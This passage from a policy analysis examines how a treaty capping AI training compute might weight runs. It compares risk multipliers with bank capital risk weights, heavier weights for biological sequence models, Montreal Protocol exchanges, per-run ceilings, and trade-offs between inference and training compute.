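If permits cost $10 million per 10^25 FLOP, another invented figure, run A's permits would cost $80 million at a multiplier of 2 and $20 million at 0.5. Its developer would gain by spending less than $60 million on safeguards that lowered the multiplier from 2 to 0.5. This incentive is the scheme's main attraction, because the regulator does not have to prescribe particular safeguards and developers have a reason to look for cheap ones that work, or at least that the evaluators accept.

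A developer facing a multiplier of 2 could also save money by using less compute, so efficiency could make up for weak safeguards. Run B, at 10^25 FLOP, would need 2×10^25 permits with a multiplier of 2, the same number as run A with a multiplier of 0.5, although B is the more capable model. To prevent this, evaluators would have to give B a higher multiplier, or the regulator would have to apply the multiplier to effective compute, as Mehta's scheme does.

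Discounts also loosen the cap. If every developer earned a multiplier of 0.5, total training compute could reach twice the number of permits. *AI Cap-and-Trade* describes a similar weakness in pollution credit programmes, which set a baseline for each company but no cap on the total, so emissions can keep growing. A minimum multiplier of 1 would prevent this, because raw compute could then never exceed the number of permits.

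### The hazard of the model and the care of its developer

Christoph's multiplier combines two quantities:

risk multiplier = h × s

Here h is the model's hazard without safeguards, relative to a reference model, and s is the share of that hazard that remains with safeguards in place. A model with h = 2 and strong safeguards (s = 0.25) has a multiplier of 0.5, as does a model with h = 0.5 and no safeguards (s = 1). The two would count equally against the cap, but if all safeguards failed, the first model's multiplier would rise to 2 while the second's stayed at 0.5.

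An ODP corresponds to h alone. The feedstock exemption takes containment into account, but it leaves the chemical's ODP unchanged. An AI treaty could likewise record h and s separately, so that everyone could see how far a low multiplier depended on safeguards.

Even h is not a fixed property of the model. Koessler and colleagues point out that risk also depends on how many malicious people might use a model, how able and willing they are, and how well society has prepared. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, they would usually count only the risk that a model adds, though they concede that the right baseline is often unclear. If a rival has already released a similar model, run A may add little risk and could get a low multiplier for that reason alone. They also worry about baselines that include the models competitors will probably release, since each company could then use its competitors'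 recklessness to excuse its own.

### When the safeguards disappear

Suppose run A earns a multiplier of 0.5 because its developer filters users' requests. If the developer later removes the filter, the multiplier should be 2, and the run should have required 8×10^25 permits instead of the 2×10^25 the developer gave up. The training can't be undone, but the regulator could demand the missing 6×10^25 permits. If other developers had already used them, however, total compute would exceed the cap for that period.

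Theft and publication are worse because anyone with a copy of the model's parameters can run it without the developer's filters, so s moves towards 1 for that copy whatever the developer does next. A developer that plans to publish a model should therefore get no discount for filters that work only on its own servers. Theft is harder to plan for. Charging the developer for extra permits after a theft would encourage good security, but it would also give the developer a reason not to report a break-in.

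One remedy is to grant the discount gradually. The regulator could apply the full multiplier of 2 at the start of training, then return the extra 6×10^25 permits in yearly instalments as long as the safeguards passed inspection. This would also delay the discount until evaluators had a model to test. The returned permits would allow more training in later years, so the regulator would have to lower those years' caps to compensate.

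### What happened when banks set their own weights

Christoph argues that financial regulators already handle similar problems through risk-weighted capital rules. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, such as its shareholders' money, that can absorb losses. Under rules set by the Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, a bank multiplies each asset by a risk weight and adds up the results to get its risk-weighted assets (*Finalising Basel III*, 2017). Its capital must be at least a certain percentage of that total. With a requirement of 10%, €100 million of loans with a risk weight of 50% would need €5 million of capital. If the weight fell to 20%, €2 million would be enough, and the bank could use the other €3 million to support more lending.

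Most banks use weights that supervisors set. Under certain conditions, others may calculate weights with their own models, based mainly on the chance that a borrower defaults and the share of the loan the bank would then lose. The Basel Committee acknowledges that these banks have an incentive to keep the weights low.

For its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), the Basel Committee tested how much the models disagreed by asking 32 large banks to rate the same borrowers, drawn from 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank gave estimates only for borrowers it had lent to. The Committee found that the banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but not on how risky they were. For many governments, the middle half of the estimates of the share lost in a default spanned 25 to 35 percentage points. If each bank had reported a capital ratio of 10%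 and then switched to the group's median risk weights, the new ratios would have ranged from 7.8% to 11.8%, with 22 of the 32 banks between 9% and 11%.

In a wider sample of banks, up to three quarters of the variation in risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. Self-interest doesn't explain all of the rest. Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks had little data, and some filled the gaps with expert judgement. Some banks also gave lower default probabilities to borrowers from their own region, which would be a problem in a treaty if national evaluators did the same.

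Ordinary borrowers default often enough for supervisors to compare banks' predictions with results. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2016) did this for 35 banks, covering mortgages, credit cards and loans to small businesses. On average the banks were slightly too cautious, and 87% to 97% of the defaults they predicted occurred, depending on the type of loan. But some banks had less than half the defaults they predicted, and others had more than 1.5 times as many. Average risk weights for mortgages ranged from 5% at one bank to 80% at another. At the extremes, these differences in modelling could move a 10% capital ratio by 2 to 3 percentage points, though many of the outlying banks had recently been through a downturn. A separate Basel Committee study of trading portfolios found that the results of banks' models usually varied more for complex positions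 than for simple ones.

Christoph's scheme relies on independent evaluators, which should reduce the bias but would not supply the missing data. The banks' agreement on rankings suggests that evaluators might agree on which AI models are riskier, but a multiplier also requires them to agree on how much riskier. An AI catastrophe is also more like a government default than a missed mortgage payment, because evaluators would have very few past cases to check their estimates against.

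### The floor under banks' models

In 2017 the Committee limited how far banks could lower their risk-weighted assets by using their own models. Under this "output floor", a bank's total can't fall below 72.5% of the figure given by the supervisors' standard weights. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS 2017) announced that banks would also have to disclose the standard figure. *Basel III*, an article by Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, calls the agreement a compromise after lengthy negotiations, so the 72.5% reflects bargaining as well as evidence. The Committee also stopped banks from using their own models for shares and restricted their use for loans to large companies and other banks. A separate backstop, the leverage ratio, requires top-quality capital of at least 3% of a bank's exposures, without weighting them by risk.

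An AI treaty could copy both limits. Suppose its standard table gave run A a multiplier of 1 and an individual evaluation gave it 0.5. A floor of 72.5% of the standard multiplier would raise the permits required from 2×10^25 to 2.9×10^25. The equivalent of the leverage ratio would be a ceiling on raw compute, regardless of the multiplier.

The floor depends on standard weights, however, and none exist for AI. Negotiators would first have to agree on a table of official multipliers. The floor would then stop an individual evaluation from lowering the result by more than 27.5%. A bank can also respond to a riskier loan by raising more capital or cutting back its lending, whereas an AI developer can't take back compute it has already used.

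### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

In principle, a risk multiplier could have the same form as an ODP:

multiplier of run X = expected harm per FLOP from X ÷ expected harm per FLOP from a reference run

Expected harm could be measured in deaths or in money, which, as Koessler and colleagues note, would put biological and cyber risks in the same unit. With a ratio, the parties would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable, at least until they set the cap. In other industries, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. But multiplying the ratio by X's FLOP cancels the compute, as it does with effective compute, and leaves only the expected harm from X. A regulator that could calculate that harm would not need to count FLOP.

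No one can yet calculate risk reliably. Koessler and colleagues explain that there have been few incidents to learn from and that researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have intelligence about possible attackers and society's weak points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear threshold.

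To make estimates harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest having different assessors estimate different parts of the problem. For a biological attack, the parts would be the idea and the acquisition, magnification, formulation and release of the weapon. No single assessor could steer the result, but errors would multiply. If each of the five estimates could be off by a factor of two, the combined estimate could be off by a factor of 32, far more than the fourfold difference between multipliers of 0.5 and 2. The result would also depend on the period covered. A 12-month limit would fit the business year but miss a weapon that took several years to develop.

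The closest thing to a risk weight in use today is the set of classes that laboratories assign to their own models, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. Each laboratory defines its own thresholds, so one company's class may not match any class at another. Koessler and colleagues also observe that the "risk thresholds" in OpenAI's 2023 framework were really capability thresholds, because OpenAI defined them by what a model could do rather than by the likelihood and severity of harm.

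These classes have an order but no ratios. Suppose run A were High and run B Critical. If High had a weight of 2 and Critical a weight of 4, A would count for more, at 8×10^25 to B's 4×10^25. With weights of 10 and 100, B would count for more, at 10^27 to A's 4×10^26, even though neither run's class has changed.

### Is a rough price better than none?

Koessler and colleagues would keep compute, capability and risk separate because each has a different function. Compute would be the first filter, capability would be the main trigger for safety measures, and risk estimates would help to decide where to set the capability threshold. Regulators or companies would first state how much risk is acceptable, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and set the threshold where the risk would become too great. Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform these decisions but not determine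 them, because the estimates are so unreliable.

A risk multiplier merges the three measures and turns a condition into a price. A developer without adequate safeguards has to stop under a capability threshold, but under a permit scheme it can continue if it can afford twice as many permits. Paying to continue makes sense for carbon dioxide, because a tonne saved in one place offsets a tonne emitted in another, but strong safeguards on one AI model don't contain another. However, Christoph describes permits as only one layer of regulation, alongside evaluations, incident reports and rules for particular applications, so a treaty could include both prices and conditions.

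Christoph responds to doubts about accuracy by arguing that imperfect pricing is better than none. The article's main example is the EU carbon market, where regulators at first issued too many permits and prices crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47%, though other policies may have contributed. But a tighter cap could repair that market because only the number of permits was wrong, and a tonne of carbon dioxide was still a sound unit. Wrong multipliers would make the unit itself faulty. Bank capital rules are a closer comparison, because their weights varied so much that supervisors restricted the models used to produce them.

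A permit scheme with a multiplier of 1 for everyone would still put a price on compute. Risk multipliers, like efficiency weights, would improve on it only if their errors were smaller than the real differences between models. Setting a multiplier too low would also do more damage than setting it too high. An undeserved multiplier of 2 would cost run A's developer money or force it to train a smaller model, while an undeserved 0.5 would let it use twice as much compute for the same number of permits. Raman and colleagues recommend thresholds that are "good, not perfect", with a margin of safety for uncertainty. For a permit scheme, that would favour a few broad surcharges and no discounts, with basic safeguards as a condition of running the model at all.

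## Should biological models carry a heavier weight?

A domain weight depends only on a model's field, so a regulator could assign it before training and without estimating the danger of a particular model. The clearest legal precedent is US Executive Order 14110, from October 2023. It required developers to report general models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but set the threshold at 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA and proteins. A model can learn patterns from these strings much as a chatbot learns patterns from text.

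The order's two thresholds in effect give biological models a weight of 1,000, though it did not use that term. Comparing a biological model's compute with 10^23 FLOP is equivalent to multiplying it by 1,000 and comparing the result with 10^26. Run C, the invented biological model, would count as 2×10^26 FLOP, five times as much as run A and 20 times as much as run B, and only its developer would have had to report. Any weight above 200 puts C ahead of A, so C would still rank first if 1,000 were almost five times too high.

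### Where the factor of 1,000 came from

The provision that sets the two thresholds (Federal Register, 2023) includes no reason for either number. Both applied only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions, which the Secretary then had to update regularly.

One plausible explanation is that officials set each threshold near the compute used by the largest models in its field. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model clearly above the biological threshold, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, and more than a dozen within a factor of ten of it. Leading companies were regularly using ten or a hundred times as much compute on their other models. If this explanation is right, the factor of 1,000 reflects how small biological training runs were rather than how much harm each operation could do. Halon-1301,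 by contrast, has a high ODP because each kilogram destroys a lot of ozone, regardless of how much factories made.

A factor based on relative size would also need updating. In 2026, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* put the compute used in the largest biological runs about two orders of magnitude below that of frontier training, which suggests a factor of about 100. Run C would then count as 2×10^25 FLOP, more than B but half as much as A.

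The order also required only information, which a government may reasonably want even about a model that is probably harmless. A treaty that banned runs above a weighted 10^26 FLOP would prohibit C and allow A, and justifying that would require much stronger evidence about their relative danger.

The biological threshold did not last long. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports on models above 10^26 operations (Akin Gump, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*) and planned a separate survey for biological models (Wilson Sonsini, *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*). The reporting duty ended in January 2025, when the order was revoked.

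The EU's presumption of systemic risk does not vary by field. Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024) found that no existing biological tool had reached the 10^25 threshold, and that it was unclear whether such tools would count as general-purpose models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, by Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, adds that the AI Act excludes models used only for scientific research. Run C is at one-fiftieth of the EU threshold and might be exempt even if it reached it.

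### How large the biological models are

Few developers of biological models publish their training compute, but it can be estimated for Evo 2, which learned from genomes across all domains of life. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × data, gives about 2.2×10^24 FLOP.

| Model | Main training data | Training compute (FLOP) | Count with a weight of 1,000 |
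|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Proteins | 6×10^23 | 6×10^26 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | Over 10^23 | Over 10^26 |
| Evo 2, larger version | Genomes | About 2.2×10^24 | About 2.2×10^27 |
| Run C (invented) | Biological sequences | 2×10^23 | 2×10^26 |

In 2024 Halstead knew of three public models above 10^23 FLOP: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica, a language model for science. Evo 2 has since passed that threshold too. Nobody has a full count, because Epoch AI's 2026 database of 1,196 models has compute estimates for only a small subset.

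Researchers also disagree about how quickly the field is growing. Epoch AI first estimated that the compute used for biological sequence models had grown 8- to 10-fold a year over six years. At that rate, if a typical leading model used a tenth of the threshold compute, its successor would exceed the threshold about a year later. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, which draws on data on more than 360 models, reports rapid growth from 2017 to 2021 and then a marked slowdown.

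### Does more compute mean more danger?

Even with a well-chosen domain weight, a biological model with ten times the compute of another would count ten times as much. The evidence that it should is weak. Epoch AI concludes that compute does not seem to be the main constraint on biological models, and may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. Data availability and quality seem to matter more. Pannu and colleagues say the field particularly lacks functional data, which describes what a sequence does in a living system.

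Biological tools also vary more than chatbots do, so Halstead expects their risk to be less closely related to compute. A large model might learn general patterns across millions of proteins, while a small one predicts a single property. Epoch AI estimates that the top protein language models use about ten times as much compute as the top specialised models, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A compute count would therefore rank the specialised models lower even if their narrow skills were more dangerous.

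The most systematic study of danger in this field is the Global Risk Index, by RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* reports that 13 of 57 advanced tools were rated "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they needed individual follow-up, while the other 29 received neither rating. A single weight for all biological models would apply equally to all 57 tools, despite these differences in rating.

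Readers cannot tell from the index whether the Red tools used more compute. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues explain in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index rates tools on their maturity, availability and abilities relevant to misuse, and does not name them. Withholding the names makes sense for security, but it prevents outsiders from matching the ratings to compute estimates.

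A higher weight would not solve the problem of small but dangerous models. Known training runs in biology have used as little as 10^17 FLOP, so the weight would have to be a billion to bring all of them up to 10^26 FLOP. A weight that large would also cover many harmless research tools, most of them from universities.

Fine-tuning makes the count even less informative. About one in five models in Epoch AI's 2026 database is a fine-tuned version of an existing model. If someone fine-tuned the model from run C for a more dangerous task with 1% of its original compute, the extra training, counted separately, would be only 2×10^24 weighted FLOP, far below the reporting threshold.

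Some experts have doubted that AI posed much biological risk. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that many studies were speculative or had weak methods, and concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. Pannu and colleagues listed examples of dangerous abilities that AI might develop, and judged that only one had been fully achieved and scientifically validated. Both assessments are more than a year old. But if the risks from general and biological models are both small or unknown, their ratio could be almost anything, and a weight of 1,000 is no easier to defend than 10 or 10,000.

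### What happens when developers leave out pathogens

The developers of Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 excluded certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens before training. Such exclusions can weaken a model's abilities in the areas of most concern while hardly changing its compute. Only about 2% of the protein sequences in UniProtKB, a major public database, come from viruses. If run C used similar data and its developer removed every viral sequence, its compute would fall by about 2%, which would lower its weighted count from 2×10^26 to 1.96×10^26 FLOP.

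A regulator could reward data exclusion with a lower weight, but the safety benefit may not last. Epoch AI warns that others can restore the missing ability by fine-tuning the model on suitable data if its developer publishes the parameters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, expects that general AI systems may increasingly help users do this. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that models trained on biological and chemical data often have openly available parameters.

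### What counts as a biological model?

The order's lower threshold covered models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data, but the provision did not define "primarily". Galactica was trained with more than 10^23 operations, mostly on scientific text but also on some protein and genetic data. Halstead counted it among the models above the biological threshold, while Epoch AI thought the threshold probably did not apply because less than half of the training data was biological. Galactica's weight therefore differs by a factor of 1,000 between the two readings.

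If "primarily" means more than half, a developer can avoid the heavier weight by adding other data. Suppose run C's developer kept the biological data and added a slightly larger amount of text, roughly doubling the compute to 4×10^23 FLOP. The training data would no longer be primarily biological, so the model's weight would fall to 1 and its count would drop 500-fold, even though it had learned from all the same biological sequences.

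A proportional rule would remove this loophole by weighting only the compute spent on biological data:

count = C × (1 + 999 × b)

Here C is training compute and b is the share of it used on biological sequences. The biological shares for runs A and B in the table are invented.

| Run | Biological share | Count if the weight applies above half | Count under the proportional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
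| A | 1% | 4×10^25 | 4.4×10^26 |
| B | 10% | 10^25 | 1.0×10^27 |
| C | 100% | 2×10^26 | 2×10^26 |
| C with added text | Just under 50% | 4×10^23 | 2×10^26 |

The proportional rule makes the added text almost irrelevant, as it should. But it also puts both general models ahead of C, because A spent 4×10^23 FLOP on biology, twice C's total, and B spent 10^24. That ranking may be right. Epoch AI calculated that a general model of B's size could include all of the roughly 7 billion known protein sequences as a minority of its data, and might match or exceed smaller models trained only on biology. But it is uncertain whether a general model learns as much from each biological sequence as a specialized model does. Under this rule, 1% of A's data also accounts for about 91% of its count, so small errors in measuring that share would matter more than large errors in measuring total compute.

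Neither rule covers what general models learn about biology from textbooks and research papers, which are not sequence data. Halstead distinguishes two concerns: chatbots might help people with little training do what experts already can, and some biological tools might let experts do something new. A weight on sequence data addresses only the second. It also doesn't account for chatbots and biological tools being used together. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents that plan a task, use outside tools and carry out complex work on their own. If the model from run A could operate the model from run C for a novice, the pair might pose a danger that neither posed alone, but run A's count would stay the same.

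### Data, purpose or tested ability

One advantage of basing the weight on data is that developers know their data mix before training. Regulators could narrow the weight to data about dangerous pathogens, which would be a better target than all of biology. But Pannu and colleagues caution against building AI evaluations around lists of pathogens. Modern biotechnology can combine parts of different organisms, so an ability may be dangerous whichever species it came from, and a list can falsely reassure people about anything not on it.

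A model's purpose is a worse basis for its weight. The EU's list of high-risk AI systems depends on how developers intend people to use the systems, and Halstead points out that no developer of biological tools intends them for weapons. The same ability may serve both vaccine research and misuse. Purposes also change after training. Researchers have adapted AlphaFold 2, which was built to predict the shapes of proteins, to predict whether mutations are harmful.

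Tested ability is closest to what a regulator wants to know. Pannu and colleagues recommend testing models before release, starting with abilities that could contribute to a pandemic, and new tests such as *ABC-Bench* (2026) measure the biological skills of AI agents. Biological design tools are harder to test, because finding out whether a tool can design something dangerous might mean making the design and studying it. Halstead therefore suggests that governments review published evidence instead, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) also presents this as an option for Britain. Such reviews work for models already in use but provide little information about a training run that has not begun.

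Capability alone does not determine risk either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) points out that the danger in biology also depends on users' access to laboratories. It proposes linking levels of capability to proportionate duties, without converting capability into a quantity of compute.

The most defensible approach would use a low threshold for biological compute as a first filter, then test what a model can do to determine its developer's duties. Koessler and colleagues recommend this division for AI generally. The threshold should apply to the compute spent on biological data, whatever its share of the total, so that training on other data as well doesn't exempt a model. At 10^23 FLOP, it would cover run C and the versions of A and B in the table. Regulators would still need another way to find dangerous models below the threshold,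 such as the automated searches for new tools that RAND plans to use in its observatory.

### Could other fields have their own weight?

The case for a domain weight is strongest in a field where the training data is distinctive and small models could cause severe harm. Cyber operations only partly fit that description. Nearly every general model trains on code, and the skill needed to find a software flaw also helps to fix it. A weight on code would therefore cover ordinary programming assistants as well as tools for attackers.

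American policy has not given cyber a heavier weight either. Executive Order 14110 kept the general threshold of 10^26 for models that foreigners might train on American cloud services and use for cyberattacks, and added a condition about the size of the computing cluster. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, agencies will use classified tests of cyber skill to decide which models the order covers, and companies' participation is voluntary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Tests suit cyber better than biology, because evaluators can try out a cyberattack on an isolated computer network, while trying out a biological attack could require creating a pathogen.

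Chemical models have a better claim to a heavier weight. Like biological models, they learn from specialised data, and small-molecule design is one of the two largest categories in Epoch AI's 2026 database. But Pannu and colleagues give priority to pandemics because pathogens can spread from person to person, which toxic chemicals do not. Chemistry might therefore deserve a lower weight than biology, though nobody has published a method for calculating how much lower.

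## Should weighted units be interchangeable?

Adding weighted units into one total lets a country exchange one item for another. If a treaty limited each country's total and gave biology a weight of 1,000, a country could cancel five runs like A and train C instead. The Montreal Protocol allows such exchanges only within groups of chemicals. AI compute needs tighter restrictions, because the danger from training depends on how much compute goes into each model, which a total does not show.

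### What the Montreal Protocol lets states exchange

The Protocol limits the weighted total for each group of substances, so a state could change the mix within a group without permission. Within Annex A, Group I, a state that gave up 100 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8, could use 80 more tonnes of CFC-12. States could therefore make cuts where they cost least.

Articles 2A and 2B of the amended *Montreal Protocol on Substances that deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) set separate timetables for CFCs and for halons, which are in Group II, so a state could not use more halon by cutting CFCs further. From January 1994, an industrialised state could still consume CFCs at 25% of its 1986 level, but no halons except for agreed essential uses. Under a shared limit, a state could have kept using halons by cutting CFCs faster, or given up a little halon to keep using a lot of CFCs. Halon-1301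 has an ODP of about 17, calculated from the 2022 assessment, so giving up one tonne of it would have allowed a state to use about 17 more tonnes of CFC-11.

Article 2, paragraph 5 also lets a state transfer any part of its production limit to another state for one or more control periods, provided that their combined production of each group of substances stays within their combined limits. For example, if two states may each produce 1,000 ODP-tonnes of a group, one can produce 1,600 and the other 400. They must notify the Secretariat of the terms and the period but do not need its approval. One purpose was "industrial rationalization", which includes moving production to avoid shortages when a plant closes.

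The rules for transferring consumption are stricter. Paragraph 5 bis covers only HCFCs and only transfers between industrialised states, and one of the two states must have consumed no more than 0.25 kilograms of Group I CFCs per person in 1989. Paragraph 8 lets the members of a regional economic organisation meet their consumption limits jointly, if all of them and the organisation itself have joined the Protocol. None of these exchanges raises the combined limit.

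### Ten small runs or one large one

Exchanges between states are harmless for ozone even though ozone loss is not strictly proportional to chlorine. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that chlorine over Antarctica had tripled from its natural level of 0.6 parts per billion with no visible effect. Once it passed 2 parts per billion, ozone collapsed each spring. But the chlorine from every source mixes, so only the combined amount matters. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the weighted emissions of each source:

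ozone loss = f(x₁ + x₂ + …)

Moving a tonne from one source to another doesn't change the sum, so it doesn't change the loss either. This holds whatever the shape of the function f, even if it has a sudden threshold.

The danger from training AI models is closer to this, where x₁, x₂ and so on are the compute of each run:

danger = f(x₁) + f(x₂) + …

Moving compute from one run to another now changes the result, unless f is a straight line. Suppose f(x) is proportional to x^p. One run of 10^26 FLOP would then be 10^(p − 1) times as dangerous as ten runs of 10^25 FLOP together, which is equally dangerous if p is 1, about three times as dangerous if p is 1.5, and ten times if p is 2. Nobody has measured p, and f may not be a smooth curve. If a dangerous ability first appeared somewhere between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, the ten smaller models would not have it.

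Test scores give a rough idea of how much it matters whether compute is concentrated in one run. At the average k of 0.168 that Ho and colleagues estimated, using ten times the compute in a single run raises a model's score by 0.39, more than a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Splitting that compute equally among ten separate runs of the same method would leave each model at the lower score.

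Ten smaller models can sometimes be more dangerous than one large one. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can already help a criminal, ten such models from ten developers give thieves ten targets, and any of the developers could carelessly release its model. A sum can therefore overstate or understate the danger of ten smaller runs, depending on the harm.

Efficiency weights do not solve this. Five reference-method runs of 10^25 FLOP add up to 5×10^25 FLOP of effective compute, the same as run B, though B is more capable than any of them. A treaty could give larger runs a higher weight per FLOP, but negotiators would have to guess p. A ceiling on each run is simpler, and negotiators can combine it with a limit on the state's total:

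| Rule | Ten runs of 10^25 | One run of 10^26 | A hundred runs of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State total of 10^26 FLOP | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |
| Ceiling of 10^25 FLOP per run | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Both | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A limit on each training run addresses the fear that somebody will train a model nobody can control. MIRI says its main aim is to ensure that no one ever trains a superintelligence, and a single run would be enough to defeat that. A limit on each state's total addresses the fear that a rival will gain too much overall capacity, or that too many capable models will be in circulation.

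Arms control treaties have limited both individual tests and the size of arsenals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped each underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons, as a precedent for its ceilings on training runs. It also cites the 1991 START treaty, which limited each side to 6,000 deployed warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The draft agreement sets ceilings on individual training runs but does not limit a state's total training compute.

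Transfers like those allowed under the Montreal Protocol would be dangerous without a ceiling on each training run. Ten states with annual allowances of 10^25 FLOP each could pool them for one run of 10^26 FLOP without raising their combined total. If states could save allowances for later years, as *AI Cap-and-Trade* would permit for inference, one state could do the same alone after ten years without training. A ceiling would prevent both, although a developer could evade it by splitting one large run into several that each stay below it.

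### How much inference can replace training?

A treaty that counted training and inference together would need an exchange rate between them. Developers already trade one for the other. They can let a finished model reason for longer or try many answers, which uses more inference compute. They can also train a smaller model on more data than usual. This uses more training compute but, as Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains, reduces the compute needed for each answer.

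The most widely used estimate comes from Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*. Their rule of thumb is that each technique can reduce either training or inference compute by about a factor of ten if the other increases by somewhat more than a factor of ten. They cautioned that the rate varies between techniques and fields. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* estimates that ten times more inference gives the same benefit as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged.

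MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. To score 70%, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), while one trained with 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

| Source | Inference needed to offset a tenfold cut in training |
|---|---|
| *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* | 10 times as much |
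| Villalobos and Atkinson | Somewhat more than 10 times |
| Forethought | 10 to 100 times |
| MIRI, on one science test | About 14 times as many tokens |

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the estimates from Forethought and *Meek Models* draw on Villalobos and Atkinson. MIRI puts its own gap at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but its token counts imply 14-fold. The gap in FLOP may be smaller still, because a model with a tenth of the training compute might have about a third as many parameters and so use about a third of the compute per token. On that assumption, the smaller model needed only about 4.5 times as much inference compute.

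Even an exact estimate would not provide a weight. In an ODP-weighted sum, a tonne of one gas always offsets the same quantity of another. The estimates for AI are ratios between percentage changes, so the number of FLOP for one purpose that offsets a given number for another depends on how much the developer already uses for each.

Suppose run A's developer used half the training compute, saving 2×10^25 FLOP, and made up for it by doubling the inference compute per answer, as the simplest model implies. *AI Cap-and-Trade* estimates that an average answer from a model with half a trillion parameters takes about 8×10^14 FLOP, and that OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day. At that volume, the extra inference would use up the saving in ten days. A secret project that needed only a million answers would use 8×10^20 FLOP of extra inference, or 1/25,000 of the saving. A rate based on popular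 chatbots would therefore greatly overstate how much inference a small group needs to replace training.

The rate also depends on the task. Suppose a model has a probability q of solving a problem on each attempt. If someone can recognise a correct answer, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q)^n

If each independent attempt has a chance q = 0.3 of success, ten attempts raise the chance of at least one success from 30% to 97%. If nobody can check the answers and the user takes the most common one, more attempts may not help. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) considers two equally likely tasks, each with one right and one wrong answer. The model is right more than half the time on one task and less than half the time on the other. As attempts increase, the overall success rate approaches 100% with a perfect checker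 but only 50% with majority voting. If the model lacks a necessary skill, so that q is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

Villalobos and Atkinson found that when answers are easy to check and failures do little harm, as with code that must pass automatic tests, developers can usefully increase inference compute by up to six orders of magnitude. Inference may therefore replace training more easily in cyberattacks, where an attacker can test whether an exploit works, than in biology, where testing a design takes laboratory work. The mathematical model in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) predicts that the advantage of inference over training shrinks as tasks get harder. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* adds that the trade-off often works only across a few orders of magnitude, after which returns diminish.

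The rate may be different again for post-training compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses Toby Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts for AIME, a mathematics contest. In his reading, 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI finds it hard to draw strong conclusions because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axis and the charts contain few data points.

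### Which activities could share a limit?

Most draft agreements set separate limits, so they don't need an exchange rate. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four drafts that specify thresholds, including Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*.

| Proposal | Training (FLOP) | Post-training | Computing speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Banned above 10^25 | No separate limit | No limit |
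| MIRI's draft | Monitored above 10^22, banned above 10^24 | Banned above 10^23 FLOP | Monitored above 16 H100s, about 1.6×10^16 |
| *A Narrow Path* | Licensed above 10^25, banned above 10^27 | Licence for changes that increase capability | Licensed above 10^17, banned above 10^19 |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Licensed above 10^25, banned above 10^27 | No separate limit | Licensed above 10^18, banned above 10^20 |

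A speed limit can restrain both training and inference, because it applies to the hardware in either case. It also delays large runs, since a run of 10^27 FLOP would take more than three years at 10^19 FLOP/s.

Pre-training runs of general models are the best candidates for a shared unit, because they produce similar models and efficiency weights can be used to compare them. Each run would still need a ceiling.

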